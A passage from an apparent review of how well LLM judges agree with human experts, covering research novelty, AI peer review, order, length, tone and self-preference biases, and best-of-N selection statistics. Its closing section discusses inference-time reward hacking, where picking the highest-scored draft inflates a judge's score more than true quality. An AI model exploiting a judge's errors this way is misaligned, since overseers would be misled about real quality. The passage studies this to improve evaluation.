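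The authors also knew that the hypotheses came from AI. That may have lowered their ratings overall, but it doesn't easily explain why a judge failed to predict which of five AI hypotheses an author would prefer. A bigger limitation is that the judges all date from 2025.

### Experts and judges choose opposite research questions

Bao and colleagues did not have experts rate human and AI ideas side by side, but Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) did in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*. They used research questions instead of full ideas, because assessing an idea also means assessing its method and its chance of working. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, has 1,434 questions reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers.

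For each question, six models each read the earlier papers that had influenced the authors and wrote five research questions. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored all the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, for addressing a gap in the literature, and for non-obviousness. Two experts then compared 50 pairs of questions on non-obviousness. Each pair contained the authors' question and the best of GPT-5.5's five, and the experts didn't know which was which.

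| Evaluator | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The experts gave the same verdict on 60% of the pairs. Each expert agreed with each judge on only 22% to 40%.

The experts agree with each other only weakly, so the results do not show that the judges reverse a clear standard the experts share. Two evaluators with the experts' overall preferences would agree on about 49% of pairs by chance, so the experts' 60% agreement gives a Cohen's κ of only 0.21. Between experts and judges, κ is 0.03 to 0.06. Once overall preferences are taken into account, a judge's verdict on a pair barely helps predict an expert's, and another expert's verdict helps only slightly more.

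The wording of the questions probably doesn't explain the difference. Gemini wrote the researchers' questions too, reconstructing them from the papers, so the judges weren't simply choosing machine prose over human prose. People checked 50 of the reconstructed questions and found that the source paper addressed every one. However, Sinhahajari and colleagues kept only published papers among the most-cited tenth of their subfield, so the experts were comparing GPT-5.5 with successful researchers rather than typical ones. An expert may also have recognised the question behind a well-known paper.

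### Five chances against one

The judges' preference for GPT-5.5 is less certain than the table suggests, because under the paper's definition the model wins if the judge scores at least one of its five questions higher than the authors' single question. A judge that scored all six questions at random, with no ties, would give the top score to one of the model's questions five times out of six, or 83% of the time.

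Gemini's 82% is almost exactly that. Ties complicate the comparison, but leaving them out doesn't change much. Gemini then favours GPT-5.5 in 91% of cases and DeepSeek does so in 74%, while random scoring would give at least 83%. With only 50 cases, these results are not good evidence that either judge would prefer a typical GPT-5.5 question to the authors'.

The same reasoning shows that Gemini didn't favour generated questions in general. When it compared the authors' questions with those from a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, it scored the authors' question above all five of Qwen's in about 40% of cases. Random scoring would do that at most 17% of the time. So Gemini evidently rated the authors' questions above most of Qwen's, even though the procedure favoured Qwen.

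Sinhahajari and colleagues don't specify who picked which of the five questions the experts saw. If a judge's score decided it, the selection would favour questions that the judge had overrated, as in a best-of-N search, which would lower its agreement with the experts. The low agreement may then be a reason for caution when selecting ideas this way, but it is a poor estimate of how well the judge does on ordinary pairs.

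The experts' own verdicts are more convincing. They preferred the authors' question in 67 of their 100 verdicts and GPT-5.5's in 26, even though GPT-5.5's question was chosen as the best of five, which should have helped the model if the selection was any good at all.

They complained that many of the generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to one background paper. Measured by embedding similarity, however, the authors' questions were closer to the background papers than the generated ones were. The judges did better when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked them specifically how tied each question was to a single source. The judges then found the authors' question less tied in 82% and 90% of the 50 cases, even though the model could again enter the best of its five questions.

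The paper also argues that these narrowness verdicts match the experts' views of non-obviousness, with agreement of up to 76%. Most of that agreement would be expected by chance when the expert and the judge both usually choose the authors' question. For the first expert, agreement was 72% and 76%, compared with 66% and 71% by chance. For the second, it was 46% and 50%, slightly below chance. Narrowness may well be a common fault of generated questions, but the judges' ratings of it barely help to predict which ones an expert will like.

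Sinhahajari and colleagues then removed some restrictions from the instructions for writing questions. Gemini's new questions were broader, and their average score for being tied to a source fell from 1.00 to 0.47 on the three-point scale. But Gemini as a judge rated their originality at 1.90, down from 2.39 for the earlier ones. A developer choosing between the two prompts by that originality score would have kept the narrower questions. In a second round with 50 of the broader questions, the experts preferred the authors' versions in 62% and 56% of cases, and agreed with the judges in 30% to 40% of them.

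### Where judges come close to people

Other studies report much higher agreement, and in several of them the judge had something specific to compare the work with.

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied AI agents that made repeated attempts at machine-learning competitions. The judge, GPT-5, read all of an agent's earlier attempts and scored how much a new one differed from them. For example, slightly lowering the learning rate scores 0, using a new kind of optimiser scores 2, and redefining the whole problem scores 4. Over 300 attempts, the judge's scores correlated with the majority verdict of three trained annotators (Spearman's ρ = 0.732). The annotators, two master's students and an undergraduate, also agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's α = 0.72).

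The correlation stayed between 0.68 and 0.71 when the researchers removed parts of the prompt, and when they checked with another model, they found no sign that GPT-5 favoured its own attempts. A much simpler measure, the distance between the embedding of a new attempt and that of the most similar earlier one, did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.637 with the annotators' judgments. But embedding distance was near chance for the hypotheses in the survey of scientists. It seems to work when there is a short list of everything the idea is supposed to differ from.

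Bhushan and colleagues also used GPT-5 to compare the agents' solutions with 877 to 3,747 human solutions per competition. The judge saw only the human solutions most similar to the one it was scoring. It gave GPT-5's solutions an average novelty of 1.42 out of 4, compared with 0.74 for solutions by people at gold-medal level. The human annotators had checked only comparisons with an agent's own earlier attempts, so the correlation of 0.732 doesn't validate this result. The judges in the survey of scientists also rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, but no person had made that comparison either.

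Agreement is higher still for proposed scientific laws. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, gave models data on 118 problems and asked for a formula for each. For real data, GPT-5.4-mini judged each formula against a rubric, with items such as whether the predicted quantity stays positive or rises when it should, and ran the formula as code where that helped. For simulated data, it compared the formula with the law that had generated the data. GPT-4.1 judged whether formulas that models had written from memory matched published ones.

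Five scientists repeated a sample of the judges' decisions without seeing the verdicts. The table shows κ between the judge and the scientists' majority label, and the range of κ between pairs of scientists.

| Decision | Judge with scientists | Scientists with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formula meet the rubric? | 0.82 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| How much of the hidden law does it recover? | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
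| Does it match the published formula? | 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.88 |

All three judges were within the human range, though they had the advantage of being compared with a majority of five, which is easier to agree with than a single scientist. Even with this advantage, the judge was at the bottom of the range on the rubric. It was probably slightly less reliable than a typical scientist, which is still impressive for a small model.

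These decisions are close to verification and didn't require anyone to judge whether the law was interesting. Deciding whether a formula contains the right term takes scientific knowledge, but there is a right answer, and the judge had most of what it needed to find it.

### Does a definite comparison explain the difference?

The results so far suggest that judges agree with experts when they can compare an idea with something definite, and fail when asked simply whether it is novel. Some evidence from the survey by Bao and colleagues supports this. When the three judges compared pairs of hypotheses directly, each correctly predicted which one a scientist thought more likely to be true 60% or 61% of the time. On novelty, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini dropped to 55% and 53%, but the Deep Research judge, the only one that could look up earlier work, stayed at 61%. The judges are different models,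 so search may not be the whole reason, but their similar results on which hypothesis was more likely to be true make it less likely that Deep Research was just better overall.

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) reports a high correlation with human ratings for a judge that compares each idea with a given set of retrieved papers. The judge's novelty scores correlated at 0.68 with the average of three doctoral students' scores, while pairs of students correlated at 0.42. A fourth student would be expected to correlate at about 0.54 with that average, so the judge's lead is smaller than it looks. With only 20 ideas, the judge's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85.

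The strongest evidence against the explanation that LLM judges are especially weak at judging novelty comes from *InsightPro* (2026). Three experts scored 72 research ideas from 12 fields on six qualities, including importance, novelty and soundness, without knowing which system had produced each idea. Averaged over the six qualities, the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. GPT-6 Astra matched the experts' level of agreement with one another on novelty and every other quality except soundness.

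Weaker judges had lower correlations, down to 0.43 for the open model Qwen3.8-27B, so the low figures in the survey of scientists may be partly out of date. The way *InsightPro* chose its ideas may also have raised the correlations. It used 12 ideas from each of six systems, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising which systems tend to produce better ideas, even if it could not tell which of a single system's ideas were better.

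A smaller study also found fairly good agreement on originality. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two annotators chose between a model's research proposal and a reference proposal, and GPT-5.1 made the same choice in about 72% of 60 comparisons. This is much higher than the 22% to 40% on research questions, but it excludes ties, which the other study counts as disagreements unless both sides call a tie. Agreement also depends on how one-sided the choices were. If the judge and the annotators each favoured the model's proposals 80% of the time, they would agree 68% of the time by chance.

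| Study | What the judge assessed | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Formulas, against a rubric or known law | κ = 0.77 to 0.84 | κ = 0.62 to 0.91 |
| Bhushan and colleagues | Attempts, against the agent's earlier ones | ρ = 0.73 | α = 0.72 |
| *Night Science* | Originality of research proposals | 72% of comparisons | not reported |
| *InsightPro* | Six qualities of research ideas | 0.59 | 0.57 |
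| Bao and colleagues | Hypotheses about the raters' own puzzles | r of at most 0.35 | not measured |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Non-obviousness of research questions | 22% to 40% of pairs | 60% of pairs |

A definite comparison seems to help, since the highest figures come from tasks that have one, but GPT-6 Astra's result shows that a judge can match experts without it. Stronger judges explain only some of the remaining differences, since GPT-5 did well on machine-learning attempts though it is older than the two judges that did badly on research questions.

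As with stories, the range of quality probably explains much of the remaining difference. An agent's attempts range from a changed setting to a new approach, and anyone who knows the field can tell these apart. The research questions came from a very capable model and from highly cited papers, so few were obviously bad, and even the experts hardly agreed.

Settling this would take a large set of generated ideas, all from one strong system, with several expert ratings each. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) points out that large tests of novelty judges have mostly used ideas written by people, while studies of generated ideas have been small. It collects conference submissions whose reviewers agreed about their originality and adds weaker ideas from an older model. This produces many labels with little effort, but it leaves out the submissions that reviewers disagreed about, which would be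 the hardest for a judge.

### AI reviewers of whole papers

A finished paper gives a judge more information than an idea does, including a method, results and a discussion of earlier work. Conferences also publish thousands of human reviews to compare the judge's assessments with. In the newest results, which depend largely on the measure, some judges do better than a human reviewer, while others give scores that have no relation to what they were compared with.

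The most favourable figures for LLM judges come from *Style over Substance?* (2026), which covers 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, the researchers measured how close one human reviewer's score was to the average of the other reviewers' scores, then did the same for three AI reviewers. A result of 1 means identical scores, and 0 means scores at opposite ends of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882, the human reviewers 0.835, GPT-5.5 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.791.

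Claude's lead over the human reviewers is not good evidence that it can distinguish better papers from worse ones. If scores follow a bell curve and two reviewers' scores correlate at less than 0.5, a reviewer who gave every paper the same middling score would be closer to the average of the others than a real reviewer would be. The correlation between conference reviewers is probably below 0.5, since the 61% agreement that Bao and colleagues found between them corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34.

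In the same study, Claude gave a randomly chosen accepted paper a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This figure is more useful because a judge that gave every paper the same score would do no better than guessing.

Correlations between LLM judges' scores and human scores vary widely. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families reviewed 50 ICLR papers. One model's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.62, and another's at about zero.

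The same AI review system can agree with human reviewers much more closely at one conference than at another. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares several such systems with human reviewers, using scores that an LLM judge inferred from the text of the reviews. A system called LLM-Review had a Spearman's ρ of 0.46 on papers from NeurIPS 2024 but only 0.08 on papers from ICML 2025, another machine-learning conference. Another system, AI Reviewer, went from 0.33 to 0.42, so the order of the two systems reversed. Inferring scores from text adds some error, so these correlations may understate how well the reviews matched.

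Changing the prompt can improve one kind of agreement with human reviewers and damage another. AI reviewers tend to give generous scores. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) found that showing them past scores and telling them to mark lower brought their average score closer to the human average but made their ranking of papers less like the human ranking. The change would therefore make the scores less useful to a conference choosing papers.

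AI reviewers seem to be weakest at ranking the best papers, where ranking matters most. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on papers that a conference had rejected, accepted as posters, or accepted as talks, the most selective category. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none reproduced the difference between posters and talks in the human ratings. They also used a narrower part of the scale than people did.

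The human reviewers had an advantage in this test because conferences decide which accepted papers become talks partly from those same reviews. Their ratings would separate talks from posters to some extent even if their enthusiasm for certain papers was mostly luck. The comparison therefore shows that the models' ratings don't match the reviewers' on which accepted papers are outstanding, but it can't show which ratings are right.

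## Controlled tests of what moves a judge's verdict

An agreement study shows how often a judge differs from experts, but not why. If a judge and an editor disagree about two lighthouse stories, the judge may have missed a plot hole, or it may tend to pick whichever story comes first. A controlled test can distinguish between these explanations. The researcher changes one feature of the comparison, such as the order of the stories, without changing the quality of either story, and checks whether the verdict changes.

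Swapping the order in which a judge sees two stories is the cleanest test, because order can't affect which story is better. If the judge names a different winner after the swap, it must be wrong one of the two times, and we can tell this without knowing which story is better. Rewriting a story in another tone is a weaker test, since the new version may really be better or worse. Judges also change some verdicts when they get the same prompt twice, so a good test subtracts those changes from the total.

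*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) ran nine kinds of test from an earlier collection, CALM, on two judge models from 2024 and five from 2026. The results give some idea of which biases have faded.

### Order of presentation

The effect of answer order used to be the best-known problem with LLM judges, and it has shrunk the most. Swapping the two answers changed 37% of one 2024 judge's verdicts and 21% of the other's, beyond the changes that repetition alone produced. For the 2026 judges, the figure was at most 6%.

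*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found more variation in a wider survey of 21 judges released between 2024 and March 2026. The share of wins for the answer shown first differed from 50% by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen was also among the most repeatable judges, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, so it made the same mistake nearly every time.

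Judges do worse when the options are close. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judge models from 2024 and 2025 compare summaries of about equal length for 200 Guardian science articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts.

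Which position a judge favoured depended on the layout of the prompt. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary printed next to the article. Each pair was shown in both orders. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary both times on 52% of pairs and the second both times on 1%. When the article came last, it chose the first both times on 7% and the second both times on 26%.

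Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't detect a difference in quality. The evidence is indirect, because the pairs whose verdicts reversed were hardly more alike than the rest. If the explanation is right, order will matter most in a best-of-N search, where the top drafts are close in quality.

The order in which a judge sees the options can also matter in creative work. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) compares people's edits of narrative videos with AI edits. The human edit won 55.6% of comparisons when the judge saw it first and 20.2% when it came second.

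Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels a fixed preference for one position, but turns contradictory verdicts into ties. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that four older open models named different winners in the two orders on 55.4% of pairs.

A Bradley–Terry model can instead include the order effect as a term b:

P(i beats j when i comes first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j + b))

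If b is 1.25, the first of two equally good stories wins 78% of the time. A story stronger by 1 wins 90% of the time in first place but only 44% in second place. Because each order shifts the result in a known direction, the model can estimate b and the strengths together. *DIAL* (2026) similarly uses statistics to remove the order effect, then calibrates several judges on a limited number of human comparisons.

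Zarei and colleagues instead let the judge answer "equal" and made it write an analysis of each summary first. Together these changes cut disagreement between the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%. But the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, against 37% to 73% when the judge wrote the analysis but could not answer "equal". Much of the gain in consistency therefore came from "equal" verdicts. Those may be right when two summaries are equally good, but a search still requires choosing one. The study also had no human ratings, so we can't tell whether the verdicts became more accurate.

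### Length and padding

The effect of length is harder to isolate than that of order because a longer answer often contains more. In the first drafts that Zarei and colleagues collected, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a consistent winner or a stated preference. They then had a program count the words and send each draft back until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. After this, the longer summary won 57%, and the average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one.

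Length control removes most of the advantage, but it doesn't show how much of that advantage was bias, since 14 extra words can include another fact. LitBench needed a similar control because Reddit readers' votes also favoured longer stories.

Two studies of the same judge models show what a simple correlation can miss. Norman and colleagues correlated the judge's verdict with the difference in length between two ordinary answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested pairs in which one answer had added filler. In both columns, a positive number means the judge preferred the longer answer.

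| Judge | Correlation on ordinary answers | Preference on padded pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

The studies used different questions, prompts and scales, so the columns are not directly comparable. Still, length appears to have little effect on any of the five judges' verdicts in the correlations, while the padded pairs show that some judges favor filler and others penalize it. Ordinary long answers differ from short ones in many other ways, and those differences can hide a bias toward length.

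The newest judges seem to penalize padding. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it, while all five 2026 judges switched their verdicts away from the better answers after the researchers padded them with phrases such as "interestingly enough". This may not be a bias, because both answers in each pair were correct and the better one was only clearer. Padding may have removed that advantage, in which case the judges were right to change their verdicts.

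Human ratings can help show whether length affects a judge's scores. Bhushan and colleagues tested whether GPT-5's errors in scoring the novelty of machine-learning attempts correlated with length, after controlling for the human score. The correlations were −0.03 for plan length and −0.07 for code length, both consistent with no effect.

### Tone and citations

Judges from 2026 are no less sensitive to tone than those from 2024. In CALM's tests of tone, a language model rewrote correct answers to mathematics and science questions to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. One angry answer about the price of two cars begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Averaged over the tests of tone and padding, the five 2026 judges preferred the better answer 94% to 98% of the time before the rewriting and 77% to 84% after it.

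Lukassen and colleagues also added invented citations. Adding one to a good answer tended to make the 2026 judges reject it, though earlier work with CALM found that judges trusted citations. The effect on accuracy depends on which answer gets the citation. This was clearest in eight typed decision models, which are similar to LLM judges but output probabilities instead of text. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had the fake citation and fell to 41% when the better one did. A test that put fake citations only on bad answers would have made this bias look like skill. But some of the citations were implausible, so it may have been sensible to distrust them.

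Restating every scientific idea in the same form before judging can limit the influence of style. Bhushan and colleagues did this when they compared agents' solutions with human ones, by having a model summarise both with the same prompt. This method cannot be used for stories, because tone and wording are part of what the judge has to assess. Making a calm lighthouse keeper angry, for example, changes the story itself.

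### A model's own text and its relatives'

A model that scores its own stories above another model's may be biased, or its stories may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) distinguishes between these explanations by comparing the judge's scores with trusted judgments of the same answers.

Awuni and colleagues show that the simple comparison can be misleading. Their judges came from four families of open models, and each judged answers from all four families, though never its own answers. By the simple comparison, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge didn't favour Yi's at all. These results partly reflected the quality of the answers, since Qwen's were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When different judges were compared on the same family's answers, every judge favoured its own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. For example, Yi's answers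 received 49.7% of the possible support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three.

Judges may prefer their own family's text partly because they find it more predictable. They gave each word of that text roughly twice the probability that they gave to words in other families' text, and controlling for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%. If judges do favour predictable text, they may also mark down unusual prose and surprising hypotheses, even in a best-of-N search where every candidate comes from the same generator.

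Self-preference has persisted since those older models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model judging a set of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Showing or hiding the models' names changed the effect by only about 8%, so hiding them is a poor remedy. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted. Self-preference could partly explain why judges rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the researchers' own.

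### Rewording the instructions

Changing the instructions can change a judge's verdicts even when the answers being judged stay the same. When Zarei and colleagues added "equal" to the allowed verdicts in their simplest prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 used it on only one of 1,200 pairs. Yet when the article came first, the share of pairs on which swapping the order changed its verdict rose from 53% to 70%.

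Order also affects judges that grade one output at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a judge's score depends on the order in which the rubric lists the possible scores and on the order of the criteria. The remedy, as with pairs, is to run the rubric in a balanced set of orders and average the scores, which takes more calls.

Some tasks are less sensitive to rewording. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) rephrased the grading instructions for judges marking answers right or wrong and found no meaningful difference. Wording probably matters less when there is a definite right answer. If so, rewording would be a bigger problem for judges of stories and novelty, as it was for the hypothesis judges that Bao and colleagues tested.

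### When a panel helps

A panel of models from different families is the usual remedy for self-preference, but shared errors limit how much it helps. If all the judges' errors have the same variance and any two judges' errors correlate at c, averaging k judges leaves this share of the variance:

c + (1 − c)/k

Averaging the scores of three judges leaves a third of a single judge's error variance if their errors are independent. If the errors correlate at 0.6, 73% of the variance remains with three judges, and 60% remains even with a thousand.

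The gains Vaugrante and Hagendorff got from a panel are some evidence that panels work, but they came from fairly simple ratings of single sentences. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a panel changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across model families. This shows that the choice of judges matters, but not that the balanced panel was right. On items where two human raters agreed, the judges' verdicts matched theirs only 57% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have matched 42% of the time.

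The tests of tone suggest that LLM judges may share errors. Lukassen and colleagues found that which prompt the judges saw accounted for 90% of the variation in whether their verdicts changed. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, so a panel of these judges would often have all reacted to the tone in the same way. The rewrites with the largest effect may really have made the answers worse, and only human ratings of the same answers could settle this.

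Models may also share tastes because they write alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. For each pair of the main models, answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests.

Unrelated answers are a weak baseline for similarity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to the same request also scored about 0.7 for similarity even when their ideas differed. Pairs in the original study still passed a stricter threshold of 0.8 two to three times as often as these same-request pairs, so some convergence remains. Models that write similarly may still judge differently, but it would be unwise to assume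 that judges from three companies have independent preferences.

### Judges that don't know the answer

The biases described so far involve features that shouldn't affect the verdict. Krumdick and colleagues tested whether judges also err because they lack the knowledge needed to identify a good answer.

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, with full solutions. Each question took about an hour to write and check. One is about how a two-year lease on telephones affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which had reference answers written by GPT-4. Before adding these questions, they found that 15 of the reference answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers dropped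 the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, they saw a right and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one. They did this with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human-written answer as the reference. Because the same models had taken the test, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows agreement with the human markers (Cohen's κ) for three of the judges.

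| Judge | Its own attempt at the question | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference, the judges agreed well with the markers only on questions they could answer themselves. A human-written reference restored most of the agreement on the other questions, so the main problem was the judges' missing knowledge, not that those questions were harder to mark. The same happened when GPT-4o marked one answer at a time. On questions it had got wrong, its κ was 0.16 without a reference and 0.81 with a human-written one.

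The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average agreement across the five judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer and 0.69 with a human-written one. With a human-written answer that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, it was 0.21. Having an expert check a model's answer is therefore cheaper than having one write an answer, and it gives much of the benefit.

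Current models can answer many more such questions. On JudgeBench, which labels answers for objective correctness, Norman and colleagues measured a κ of 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Better judges can grade more questions without a reference answer, but some questions will still be beyond them.

Experts usually cannot write the kind of reference that improved the judges' marking for a new scientific hypothesis, because nobody knows yet whether it is true. A judge can still check whether the hypothesis contradicts known results. Beyond that, it has only its own expectations, much like a judge that uses its own answer as the reference. GPT-4o did worse with its own wrong answer as the reference than with no reference, which suggests that a judge could reject a true hypothesis because it expected something else. Nobody has tested this directly. A researcher could have judges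 predict the results of unpublished experiments and rate the competing hypotheses, then check whether the ratings are good only where the predictions were right.

It is less clear how this lesson applies to stories, because a story has no correct answer for the judge to know. A model might also be able to recognise a better story than it could write, as many readers can. The most effective repair, giving the judge an expert's answer, is not available for stories because no expert can write an answer that settles which story is better.

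### Responses that divide readers

Even a judge free of all these biases would have trouble when people want different things. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 responses to open-ended requests and collected 25 ratings for each of 500 pairs. Most agreement studies have only a few raters per item, too few to distinguish a response that everyone finds average from one that half the raters love and half dislike.

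One study compared the average human rating of each response with scores from four LLM judges and six trained reward models, and with the probability that each of 56 ordinary language models assigned to the response. The correlations were lower among responses of similar quality and among those on which the raters disagreed most.

Some of this drop would occur with any judge, because choosing responses of similar quality narrows the range of scores. Responses that divide people also tend to have average scores near the middle of the scale, and those averages are less precise. So the result doesn't prove that judges are especially bad at assessing divisive work.

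Two stories can have the same average rating because some readers prefer one and some prefer the other. Jiang and colleagues point out that reward models often give such responses different scores. A search that keeps the higher-scoring story then serves the same group of readers every time, even though readers as a whole had no preference.

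## What theory says about selecting with an imperfect judge

A best-of-N search keeps the draft that the judge scores highest. The gain in quality over an ordinary draft depends on the number of drafts and on how closely the judge's scores follow true quality, which is what the developer would measure with unlimited expert time. A simple statistical model predicts this gain, and the cases where the model fails help explain how a larger search can produce worse results.

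### The gain when scores and quality follow a bell curve

Suppose that the judge's scores and the true quality of a generator's drafts are jointly normal: each follows a bell curve, and they correlate at r. Measure both in standard deviations from the average draft. A draft with judge score J then has quality

Q = rJ + √(1 − r²) × e

where e averages zero and is unrelated to the score. The search selects on J alone, so the winner's e still averages zero. If m(N) is the average value of the highest of N draws from a standard bell curve, then

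expected gain in quality = r × m(N)

The table shows this gain in standard deviations.

| Candidates (N) | Perfect judge (r = 1) | r = 0.76 | r = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.17 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.93 | 1.35 |

The best judge in the survey by Bao and colleagues correlated with scientists' judgments at about 0.35. Using a judge with that correlation to choose from 100 candidates gains 0.88 standard deviations, about as much as using a perfect judge to choose from three. That is still useful, because a draft 0.88 standard deviations above average is better than about 81% of drafts.

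For large N, m(N) is roughly √(2 log N), so each equal increase in the gain takes more candidates than the last. Doubling the gain of a best-of-10 search takes about 570 candidates, and doubling the gain of a best-of-100 search takes more than two million. Doubling r would double the gain at any N.

Picking the candidate that a judge scores highest raises the score more than the quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. If a judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and r is the correlation between score and quality, then only a fraction r² of the increase in score is an increase in quality. That fraction is 58% when r is 0.76 and 12% when r is 0.35. The judge's own scores are therefore likely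 to overstate the improvement.

### Converting a reported τ into r

Many agreement studies report Kendall's τ. For jointly normal scores without ties, the conversion is

r = sin(πτ/2)

Gan and colleagues report a τ of 0.55 for their judge, which converts to an r of about 0.76. At that r, a search over 100 candidates gains as much as a search over 22 would with a perfect judge. A τ of 0.2 converts to an r of only 0.31. Spearman's ρ barely needs converting, because under the same assumptions it differs from r by less than 0.02.

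The converted figure predicts the gain only if the correlation holds among drafts for the same prompt and still holds among the highest-scoring drafts. Agreement studies often test neither condition. The LitBench reward model's 78% accuracy on Reddit pairs converts to an r of 0.77, but when readers chose between the stories it ranked best and worst out of 64 generated ones, their choices implied an r of about 0.05. Part of that drop may come from noise in individual readers' choices, which upvotes reduce by averaging over many readers.

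### Agreement across prompts and within one prompt

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much differences between prompts inflate a judge's correlation with reference scores. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores.

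Landesberg also calculated recovery, the share of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice that the actual judge achieves. In the normal model, recovery equals r for every N, because the actual judge gains r × m(N) and a perfect judge gains m(N). Scores from five judges on a smaller sample of 500 prompts can test this prediction.

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
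|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation for all five judges, so the simple model works well here. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, so the table is stronger evidence for the model than for the accuracy of any particular judge.

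In the main test, GPT-5 recovered 21% of the possible improvement, somewhat less than its within-prompt correlation of 0.27 would predict, partly because it gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. When it compared two answers directly, recovery rose to 61%, though some of those pairs were deliberately easy. Direct comparison did not help in a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed token budget.

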